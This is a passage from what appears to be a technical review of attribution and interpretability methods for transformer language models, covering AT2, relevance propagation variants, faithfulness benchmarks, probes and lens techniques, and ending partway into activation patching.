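A language model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 1,024 attention weights for every pair of tokens. People who use attention as an explanation often average these weights, which counts every head equally. But some heads copy information that the answer depends on, while others put most of their weight on an attention sink. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use ablations to learn which heads' weights are informative. Their method, AT2 ("attribution with attention"), treats the weights as raw measurements that need calibrating.

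### One coefficient per head

AT2 scores the sources of a response, which can be the sentences or single tokens of the text in the prompt. Training has four steps:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's response to each.
2. For each prompt, make 32 random ablations. Each source has a 50% chance of removal, and no head can attend to the removed tokens.
3. After each ablation, record the probability that the model gives to a sentence of its original response.
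4. Fit one coefficient per head, so that the predicted effects of the ablations correlate as closely as possible with the measured ones.

The score of a source s is then a weighted sum of attention:

score(s) = Σ over layers ℓ and heads h of θ_ℓh × a_ℓh(s)

Here θ_ℓh is the head's coefficient, and a_ℓh(s) is the head's total attention to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the response. To explain a new response, AT2 only has to read the attention weights and apply the formula.

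Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and a prompt has three sentences. Training gives head A a coefficient of 2 and head B a coefficient of 0.1.

| Source | Attention, head A | Attention, head B | Average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.21 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Averaged attention ranks sentences 1 and 3 equally. AT2 ranks sentence 1 far above the others because head A's attention predicted the ablation effects in training and head B's hardly did.

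Heads in real models differ in a similar way. Cohen-Wang and Chuang's team gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, a report on a football game and asked about a kicker's field goals. One head in layer 19 put high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the answer, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaged attention was highest on an apparently arbitrary token.

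### Two tests of the scores

The top-k drop measures whether a method finds the most important sources. It is the fall in the log-probability of the response when the k highest-scoring sources are missing:

top-k drop = log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without the top k sources)

Suppose the response in the example has a probability of 0.60, which falls to 0.06 without sentence 1 and to 0.50 without sentence 3. A method that ranked sentence 1 first would get a log-probability drop of ln(0.60/0.06) = 2.30, while one that ranked sentence 3 first would get ln(0.60/0.50) = 0.18.

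The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether the scores also predict the probability of the response when arbitrary groups of sources are missing. For each of many random ablations, the prediction is the sum of the remaining sources' scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured probabilities. In the example, AT2's scores sum to 0.48 without sentence 1 and 1.43 without sentence 3, which matches the order of the measured probabilities, 0.06 and 0.50. The averaged attention scores sum to 0.50 in both cases.

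A high LDS satisfies the agreement condition for faithfulness, at least for the order of the effects. It doesn't establish validity, since ordinary language models don't train on prompts with half the text masked.

### Results and costs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three question-answering datasets. They also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for which the sources included the model's own written reasoning. They compared AT2 with averaged attention, with gradients, and with a separate regression for each response, fitted to between 32 and 256 ablations of its prompt.

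AT2 consistently did better than gradients and averaged attention on both measures, and about as well as the separate regressions that used a substantial number of ablations. Averaged attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. In the table, a forward pass runs the model once over the text, and a backward pass computes its gradients.

| Method | Cost of setting up | Cost of each explanation |
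|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | None | Reading the weights |
| AT2 | About 64,000 forward passes | Reading the weights, or under half the time of a forward pass if they need recomputing |
| Gradients | None | At least one backward pass |
| Separate regressions | None | 32 to 256 forward passes |

Training AT2 takes as many passes as producing 2,000 explanations with 32 ablations each, or 250 with 256 ablations each. AT2 therefore makes sense for someone who needs many explanations of one model, but hardly for explaining a single response.

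The AT2 scores also helped the model answer questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires two passages from a longer list. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages and running the model again improved its answers more than selecting passages by averaged attention or by 32 ablations did.

### What the coefficients leave open

These results agree with the outcome of the original dispute over attention. Attention weights contain usable information about what a model relied on, even where their average is a poor guide. But a large weight didn't necessarily cause the output. If two heads always attend to the same words and only one copies anything useful, the regression can credit either. Correlated features in a random forest share credit just as arbitrarily.

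A sum of scores also can't represent interactions, such as the one between "dull" and "tedious" in the film review. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention contributes to the model's whole predicted distribution. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, although only one appears in the response.

The coefficients may not hold for unfamiliar inputs either, such as medical records. They transferred well from a general set of instructions to the test datasets, and from tokens to sentences, but these tests cover only a few kinds of English text. Running ablations on a sample of the new texts would be a sensible check.

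In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that estimates the leave-one-out effects of all tokens in a prompt. With 99% probability, the estimates are within an error proportional to ε. The algorithm uses on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε model evaluations, regardless of prompt length. For ε = 0.01, that is about 215 times an unknown constant. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better.

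The guarantee assumes stability, which means that if we write the output as a power series in how strongly each token is suppressed, the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B. Each evaluation computes derivatives through the model, so it takes more compute than an ordinary forward pass and requires access to the model's internals.

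### Weights that fast code never stores

The attention weights may not be stored after the model computes them. For a text of 10,000 tokens, a model with 1,024 heads would have about 100 billion weights, which would take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention compute the weights in small blocks and discard each block after using it.

AT2 needs only the rows of the attention tables that belong to the response. For a 30-token sentence, these rows hold about 300 million attention weights, or 0.6 gigabytes, and the software can recompute them from saved hidden states. On Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing them was more than twice as fast as one forward pass and eight times as fast as a backward pass. Whoever runs the model has to save the hidden states, so a customer who receives only text can't use AT2.

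### Image regions in reasoning models

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models that reason in writing about an image. Its method, vStream, uses a separate vision model to divide the image into regions, typically 16 to 128. It then learns one coefficient per head from 32 random maskings of each training image. While the reasoning model writes one step, vStream scores the regions for the previous step.

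The table gives averages over five kinds of task for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. AttnLRP is a form of relevance propagation, and token activation maps use the model's intermediate activations.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
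| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

On the other three models, vStream had an average LDS of 0.70. It roughly matched the best slow methods in about a hundredth of the time. Random scores reach 0.31 rather than 0, probably because the sum of positive scores reflects how many regions are missing. Averaged attention, at 0.40, is therefore only a little better than chance.

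Coefficients transferred less well between tasks than they did for text. Those learned on mathematical diagrams scored 0.72 on other diagrams but 0.54 on scanned documents. Training on a mixture of tasks removed most of this loss. Coefficients learned from natural images scored 0.67 on radiology images, compared with 0.66 for AttnLRP.

A more serious weakness is that Kang and colleagues trained vStream only on cases where the model answered correctly. When the reasoning was going wrong, predicted effects matched actual effects less closely about a fifth of the way through. The scores are therefore least reliable for the mistakes a user would most want to understand.

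### Finding evidence that people would mark

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) adapted AT2 to language models that pick an answer from a fixed list without writing text. It trained the coefficients on leave-one-out effects and used attention from several positions at the end of the prompt instead of just the last one. The method added 2% to 7% to the running time. On 3,279 questions, it found the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence more often than either AT2 or separate regressions with 128 ablations did.

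This is a test of plausibility, and Cheng and colleagues state that they want evidence relevant to the question, not the text that influenced the model. In their results, the two are not always the same. The method agreed with the annotators better than leave-one-out did on 20 of 24 models, even though it was trained only on leave-one-out effects. Part of the advantage came from texts that contain the same evidence twice, where removing either copy changes little. Another part came from questions that the model could answer without the text, so it didn't need the highlighted passage. The method also often found the right passage when the model's answer was wrong, which helps a user check the answer but doesn't explain the mistake.

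### Raising attention on chosen words

AT2 reads the weights without changing them, so it can't show what would happen if the model attended to something else. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this for function words, by which they mean articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. Their hypothesis was that such words relay information along a sentence, so that more attention to them should help the model use earlier context. In every head and layer, they added a constant δ to the scores of function words before softmax:

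attention weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B), where B is δ for function words and 0 for other tokens

With δ = 2, the average attention on function words rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. There was almost no benefit.

| Model | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at long ones, about zero overall |
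| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what their hidden states contain, not how much attention they receive. As evidence, they report that inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words, but they also inserted the random words in different places.

The experiment is too limited to settle the question. The largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, and both LLaMA results rest on two random seeds. The researchers confirmed the rise in attention only for words five tokens back, while many of the null results concern words 40 to 90 tokens back. The rise is also smaller than expected. A δ of 2 multiplies a word's share by 7.4 before rescaling, so if function words held 30% of a head's attention, each one's weight should grow about 2.5 times. The paper reports the effects as points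 of "degradation", which its only formula defines as the fall in attention with distance, so it's unclear how directly these points measure the model's predictions.

Raising attention to chosen words can help when those words contain something the model needs. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three methods that help a model follow an instruction by increasing attention to it. PASTA reduces the attention weights of all other tokens in selected heads, SpotLight keeps the instruction's share of attention at or above a minimum, and InstABoost adds a fixed amount to the instruction's attention scores in all heads. InstABoost is nearly the same as Dangal and Shakya's intervention, which suggests that the choice of words matters more than treating all heads alike.

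PASTA adds about a second per sample and nearly doubles memory use, according to *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026). That paper's method edits the inputs to attention instead and adds 0.03 seconds. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out that steering the attention weights leaves out the value vectors.

The effect also depends on the head. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) looked for heads in language models that attend to linguistically relevant pairs of words, across four translation directions. Increasing some of these heads' attention between such words improved the translations.

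## Tracing a transformer's output back to its input tokens

AT2 needs about 64,000 forward passes of training before it can explain any response. Other methods, which need no training, trace one output, such as the logit for "negative review", back through the layers to the input tokens. They use the value vectors and the MLPs as well as the attention weights.

The simplest of these methods, gradient × input, multiplies each entry of a token's vector by the derivative of the output with respect to that entry, then adds up the products. The score measures how sensitive the output is to the vector's length, so a score of 3 means that making the vector 1% longer would raise the output by about 0.03. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that gradient methods explain how the logit would change, not the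 logit itself.

For a linear function, the input scores add up to the output. If the output is 3x₁ + 2x₂ and the inputs are 2 and 1, the scores are 6 and 2, and the output is 8. But if the output is the product of two inputs, 2 and 3, each input scores 6 and the total is 12, twice the output of 6. Transformers contain many such products because attention multiplies weights by value vectors.

Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean of a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the numbers changes almost nothing, and the gradient × input scores cancel almost completely. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved that the fraction of the total that remains after this step is ε/(variance + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only 0.001% remains.

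### Dividing the output layer by layer

Relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the output itself. Suppose neuron j in a linear layer computes zⱼ = Σ xᵢwᵢⱼ and already holds a relevance of Rⱼ. Each input receives the share of Rⱼ that it contributed to zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σ over neurons j of (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

The shares for each neuron add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and any bias terms absorb some of the relevance. At an activation function, which transforms each number separately, the relevance passes through unchanged.

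Suppose "dull" and "film" enter a small network as the numbers 2 and 1. One hidden neuron adds them and gets 3, and another subtracts "film" from "dull" and gets 1. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves both unchanged. The output neuron multiplies them by its weights, 2 and 4, and adds the results to get 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10.

- The first neuron contributed 6 to the output and the second 4, so these are their relevances.
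- "Dull" supplied two-thirds of the first neuron's value and "film" one-third, so they receive 4 and 2.
- "Dull" supplied 2 to the second neuron and "film" −1, for a value of 1. They receive 2 × 4 = 8 and −1 × 4 = −4.

"Dull" scores 12 and "film" scores −2, which add up to 10. Gradient × input gives the same scores here, as it does in any network built only from bias-free linear layers and ReLUs.

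Leave-one-out gives "film" the same score, −2, because the output rises from 10 to 12 without it. Without "dull", the second neuron's value would be −1, which the ReLU replaces with zero. The output falls to 2, so "dull" gets a leave-one-out score of 8 instead of 12. The two methods would give the same scores if there were no ReLU.

### Products, softmax and normalisation

Ali and colleagues extend relevance propagation to transformers with a method that later papers call CP-LRP. It treats the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant, which makes this step linear. It also treats the attention weights as constants, so a head's output is a linear function of the value vectors and the ordinary rule applies.

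AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues (2024), uses the same rule for normalisation but also assigns relevance to the attention weights. Whenever the model multiplies two numbers, each receives half of the product's relevance. The relevance of the weights then passes back through the softmax by a first-order approximation, and from there to the queries and keys:

relevance of a score = score × (relevance of its weight − weight × total relevance of all the weights)

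The scores here are the numbers that enter the softmax. Suppose a head updates "film" using two tokens. "Dull" has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 3, and "film" has a weight of 0.4 and a value of 0.5. The output is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2, and we give it a relevance of 2.

CP-LRP assigns 1.8 to "dull" and 0.2 to "film". AttnLRP assigns half of each amount (0.9 and 0.1) to the values and the other half to the weights. If the scores before softmax are 1.41 and 1, their relevances are 1.41 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.42 and 1 × (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.30. Half of each relevance goes to the token's key and half to the query of "film", which receives 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06. In total, "dull" receives 0.9 + 0.21 = 1.11 and "film" receives 0.1 − 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.01.

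These add up to 1.12, so 0.88 of the relevance is lost in the softmax. Arras and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that softmax produces positive weights even when every score is zero. Part of the output therefore comes from the softmax, much as it would from a bias.

AttnLRP accounts for why a head attended to one word and not another, which CP-LRP ignores. If a word's only role is to direct a head's attention towards a different word, CP-LRP gives it no credit through that head. However, AttnLRP's softmax approximation can be poor, which matters in the tests below.

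Neither method needs special code for every layer. Ali and colleagues showed that CP-LRP gives the same result as gradient × input if the software treats the attention weights and standard deviations as constants when it computes the gradient. Arras and colleagues extended this trick to AttnLRP, and it ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

### Splitting the logit by layer and token

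*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) presents ALTI-Logit, which starts from the residual stream. The final hidden state is a running sum, so the logit is also a sum, with one term for each attention part, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector. ALTI-Logit then splits each attention term by the position the information came from, again with the weights and normalisation held fixed.

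By the middle layers, the hidden state at a position mixes information from several words, so ALTI-Logit estimates how much of each hidden state comes from each input word. Like attention rollout, it does this by multiplying tables of contributions across layers. Rollout builds these tables from the attention weights alone, while ALTI-Logit also uses the transformed vectors. In Ferrando and colleagues' example, the hidden states at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit for "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first hidden state and a quarter of the second, so its contribution to the logit is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

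This method assigns the MLP terms to their layers rather than to input tokens. If the MLPs contribute 9 to a logit of 20, the token scores add up to only 11, and the method doesn't show which tokens led the MLPs to contribute the other 9.

| | Gradient × input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Differentiates them | Holds them fixed | Gives them half the relevance | Holds them fixed |
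| Softmax | Differentiates it | Skips it | Approximates it | Skips it |
| Normalisation | Differentiates it | Holds the divisor fixed | Holds the divisor fixed | Holds the divisor fixed |
| MLPs | Traces through them | Traces through them | Traces through them | Stops at their outputs |
| Smallest unit scored | One number in a vector | One number in a vector | One number in a vector | A token or head |
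| Cost | One forward and one backward pass | The same | The same | Two forward passes |

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues compared these methods on about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the difference between the two logits and checked whether the highest scores fell on the verb's subject, which an automatic parser had identified. They used only sentences where the model chose correctly.

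The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. "Gradient size" uses the length of the gradient without multiplying it by the input. ALTI-Logit would need a substantial redesign to work on BERT.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| CP-LRP | 69% | 56% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
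| AttnLRP | 78% | 64% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Gradient size | 78% | 56% | 59% | 58% | 28% | 28% |
| Gradient × input | 29% | 21% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
| Random scores | 8% | 8% | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

Gradient × input did no better than random scores on GPT-2 small. AttnLRP was the best method on Llama but ranked below ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP on GPT-2. The models have mostly similar components, and Arras and colleagues could not explain this reversal. On Llama, ALTI-Logit also gave high scores to the marker at the start of the text, which often serves as an attention sink.

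Even the better methods spread their scores widely. No method placed more than 41% of its positive relevance on the subject in any model.

The results also depend on how the test treats the other words. One measure was based on the assumption that the subject should get a positive score and every other word a zero or negative score. Gradient × input ranked first on this measure for all six models, and the relevance methods did worse than random scores. Arras and colleagues concluded that the assumption was wrong.

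Labeling errors in the test data also affect the scores. In a similar earlier test, Ferrando and colleagues marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even if it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit's average reciprocal rank (1 if the subject ranks first, ½ if it ranks second) was about 0.60 in their test and 0.81 on the corrected data.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

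*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests CP-LRP and AttnLRP on BERT models that classify the sentiment of single sentences (SST) and whole movie reviews (IMDB). It measures how well each method's scores correlate with leave-one-out scores. It also runs deletion tests, which remove words from most to least relevant and, separately, from least to most relevant, then compare how the output changes. With a good ranking, the output falls quickly in the first order and slowly in the second, so a larger difference is better.

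| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

(Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.)

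On single sentences, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP did slightly better on deletion. On whole reviews, CP-LRP did better on both measures, though its correlation with leave-one-out was only negligibly higher.

To find the source of the difference, You and colleagues replaced AttnLRP's attention rule with CP-LRP's in some layers but not others. Agreement with leave-one-out improved most when they changed the middle and later layers. They suggest two reasons why the softmax rule goes wrong. First, when a head spreads its attention evenly by default, the rule still assigns relevance to every word, including words whose removal would change nothing. Second, when the scores are large but similar, the first-order approximation describes the effect of a tiny change, which may be very different from the effect of removing a word. Their experiments on trained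 language models cover only BERT, so different layers may be responsible in Llama.

### Cells and a known gene network

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) applies relevance propagation to transformers that read gene activity in single cells. Cell2Sentence lists a cell's most active genes as text for a language model, while scGPT reads gene names together with their activity levels. The researchers ran deletion tests on predictions of cell type. Scores can be compared only within a column.

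| Method | Cell2Sentence, 410 million parameters | Cell2Sentence, 2 billion parameters | scGPT, blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, CP-LRP's attention rule | 1.20 | 1.09 | 4.95 |
| Relevance propagation, AttnLRP's rule | 1.28 | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
| Attention rollout | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Gradient × input | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

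Both versions of relevance propagation beat every other method on all three models, and attention rollout was no better than chance on two of them. The choice between the two attention rules made far less difference.

In a second experiment, the researchers simulated cells from a network of 128 genes in which they knew which genes regulate which. They trained a model to predict how cells respond when an experimenter changes the activity of one gene, then used relevance propagation to trace each predicted response back to its inputs. If the model had learned the network, a gene's relevance should be highest for the genes it regulates directly. They did not test attention rollout on this task.

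The relevance of a gene's activity before the change identified its direct targets modestly better than chance. None of 999 randomly rewired networks matched the relevance scores as well as the true network did. But the scores didn't show whether a gene raised or lowered its targets' activity. The relevance of the input that specifies the change did better, but only about as well as the model's predictions of which genes would change, and getting those predictions requires only query access.

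Despite these results, relevance propagation may have described the model fairly accurately. The model itself had learned the network imperfectly. Over all genes, its predictions had a larger error than predicting the average changed cell every time (0.855 against 0.606). When the researchers removed the input that specifies the change, the effects closely followed its relevance scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

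Early in training, relevance scores, which require internal access, already picked out regulated genes better than those of untrained models, while the predicted changes did not. For this test, the researchers assumed that a biologist would know the regulation of only the six most affected genes per experiment. But the scores matched the true network no better than they matched rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of connections. They mostly identified genes that respond strongly and did not separate direct targets from indirect ones.

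### Why the rankings differ

The methods rank differently across tests partly because the tests measure different things. On BERT, AttnLRP found the subject of a verb more often than CP-LRP did, while CP-LRP matched leave-one-out more closely on short sentences. The tasks also differed, but there is no reason to expect one method to do best on every test.

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time, but a deletion test soon removes many together. In the earlier film review, removing "dull" lowered the logit by 0.2 and removing "tedious" lowered it by 0.3, but removing both lowered it by 2.0. Suppose the review also contains "cheap", whose removal lowers the logit by 0.4 regardless of the other words. Leave-one-out ranks "cheap" and "tedious" highest, and removing those two lowers the logit by only 0.7. A method that ranked "dull" and "tedious" highest would agree less with leave-one-out but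 do much better on a deletion test. Repeated evidence like this probably explains why leave-one-out did so poorly on deletion for IMDB's long reviews.

The subject-verb agreement test removes nothing from the input. It takes the correct answer from grammar, but a model may get the verb right in another way. In "many people have", both "many" and "people" indicate a plural. Ferrando and colleagues left out two sets of sentences for this reason. An explanation that credited "many" would lose points even if the model had relied on that word, so the test partly measures plausibility. The gene network has a similar weakness, since it describes how the data arose and not what the model learned.

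In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) object that deletion tests mix up the effects of different parts of an image by removing them cumulatively, so the last parts are removed only after everything else is gone. They instead divide the image into groups of pixels by score, blank each group separately, and compare the groups in pairs. Each pair counts in favour of the explanation if the group with the higher score has the larger effect, and against it otherwise, with pairs weighted by their difference in scores.

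Suppose three groups have scores of 5, 3 and 1, and blanking them lowers the model's confidence by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Blanking the first group lowers confidence more than blanking either of the others, which matches its higher score, so the test adds the score differences, 2 and 4. Blanking the second group lowers confidence less than blanking the third, despite its higher score, so the test subtracts their difference, 2. The result is (2 + 4 − 2)/(2 + 4 + 2) = 0.5, and a perfect result is 1. Across three image datasets and three models, the results of this test correlated at only about 0.2 with those of four standard deletion measures. Wu and colleagues also report that the standard measures sometimes failed to distinguish advanced explanation methods from random scores.

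How well a method performs also depends on the task. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) present another method that works backward, with adjustable shares for the value, query and key paths. CP-LRP corresponds roughly to putting the whole share on the value path. They tested the new method on Llama 3.1 8B by blanking either the highest-scoring tokens or all the others. On questions about a passage, it scored 74.8, and the average attention weight from the last token nearly matched it at 72.4, while attention rollout scored 28.9 and gradient × input 29.2. On movie reviews, the new method scored 30.2 and average attention only 11.5. Average attention may do well on questions because the answer often depends on a few words that the last token attends to directly. The comparison didn't include CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

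Relevance propagation has nevertheless beaten gradient × input by a wide margin in every direct comparison here that removes inputs. It has also beaten attention rollout wherever researchers included it. The evidence doesn't favour either CP-LRP or AttnLRP over the other in general. There is some reason to prefer CP-LRP for estimating how removing a single word would change the output, at least on models like BERT, but running leave-one-out itself is better if the text is short.

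### Relevance for positions

A transformer also receives the position of each token, and the methods above assign no score to it. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) introduces PA-LRP, which treats each input as a pair of a token and its position. In models that add a position vector to the token vector at the start, the linear rule divides the relevance between the two. Llama and many other language models instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the position. In each layer of these models, PA-LRP takes half of the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to the rotated queries and keys and gives it to the rotations. CP-LRP can't be extended in this way because it gives queries and keys no relevance.

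The gains on language models were mostly small. In one test on Llama 3 8B with multiple-choice questions, the score rose from 0.365 for AttnLRP to 0.377. The relevance of positions alone scored 0.374. This relevance can also reflect the word at each position, because the relevance that reaches a rotation depends on how strongly the model used the query and key there, and these contain information about the word. The result therefore doesn't show that positions matter more than words.

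Part of the improvement also comes from adding up only the positive relevance from each layer, so that negative relevance in one layer can't cancel positive relevance in another. Without this step, PA-LRP did worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures for Llama 2 7B.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

Relevance propagation has been slow to spread because each new architecture needed its own rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids this by defining rules for basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, rather than for whole layers. Its software, DynamicLRP, follows the computation graph, the record of operations that a deep-learning library keeps to calculate gradients.

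This record lacks some of the numbers that relevance propagation needs. Dividing the relevance of a sum a + b requires the values of a and b, but the library doesn't store them because the gradient of a sum doesn't depend on them. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, and then completes the postponed steps.

DynamicLRP's rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models. The models included language models, image and speech models, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. On an image transformer, it matched AttnLRP's deletion score of 1.46, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients and about zero for gradient × input. It ran about 60% faster than the AttnLRP software but used two-thirds more memory.

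The software covers an operation if it has a rule for it, but that rule may not give faithful scores. For the image transformer, Lee and Millan Arias still chose settings by hand and sent relevance only through the value vectors, skipping the softmax as CP-LRP does. Anyone applying the software to a new architecture has to make and test similar choices.

Lee and Millan Arias call their method model-agnostic, but it needs the computation graph and the intermediate results, so query access alone isn't enough. It also can't explain a random forest, which has no such graph. Relevance propagation is now much like gradients in that it requires internal access but doesn't depend on one kind of neural network.

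## Reading and changing a transformer's hidden states

Relevance scores show which input tokens contributed to an output, but not the intermediate results the model computed from them. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have derived "Texas" from "Dallas" and then the capital from "Texas", or it may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. In both cases, "Dallas" and "capital" could get high scores. To tell the two apart, researchers look for "Texas" in the hidden states between input and output.

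Reading a hidden state is enough to test whether it contains information about Texas, but testing whether the model uses this information to produce "Austin" requires changing the hidden state and measuring what happens to the output.

### Probes and information the model ignores

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. To test for Texas, a researcher could run the model on sentences about 2,000 cities, save each city's hidden state h at layer 15, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

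p(Texas) = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for cities in Texas and close to 0 for the rest. With h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, 1) and b = −1, the sum is 3 and the probability is 0.95. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, which gives a linear classifier enough freedom to separate 2,000 training cases perfectly even if their labels are random. So only accuracy on new cities counts as evidence.

High accuracy on new cities shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it. A probe could probably also recover whether a city's name starts with D, which has no bearing on the state capital. Madsen and colleagues cite Ravichander and colleagues (2021), whose probes recovered features that the model didn't use for its predictions. They also cite findings that probes can score well on randomised word vectors, and that probes for grammar don't carry over from one kind of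 text to another.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens needs no training. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here W is the output matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and norm is the final normalisation. The lens can be applied at intermediate layers because every layer adds to the same running sum. If it shows "Texas" at layer 15 and "Austin" at layer 25, the model may have computed the US state before its capital.

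The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent words in the same way as the last layer. It also favours words that could come next, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, addresses both problems with the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix J:

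Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

For each layer, J is the average effect of a small change in the hidden state on the final hidden states at the same and later positions. The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts. If J leaves the hidden state unchanged, the formula is the logit lens. Suppose hidden states have two entries and the output matrix takes the score for "Texas" from the second, but layer 15 stores "Texas" in the first, as (1, 0). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "Texas" a score of 0. If J turns (1, 0) into (0, 2), the Jacobian lens gives it a score of 2.

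*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains why the later positions matter. A model that reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. In the paper's quantitative tests, a version of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single position was only slightly better than the logit lens. The review also compares the Jacobian lens with the tuned lens, which uses regression to predict the final hidden state from the middle one. The regression can pick up conclusions that usually follow from the middle hidden state but that later layers have not yet computed.

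When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the Jacobian lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens's output was mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, a limit that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to remove. The review reports replicating the paper's core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but still predicts that the lens will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. J is an average over other prompts, so a word in the lens's output doesn't prove that the model used it for a particular answer.

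### Activation patching

Activation patching tests use directly. It copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and measures the change in the answer. For the capital question, the procedure has three steps:

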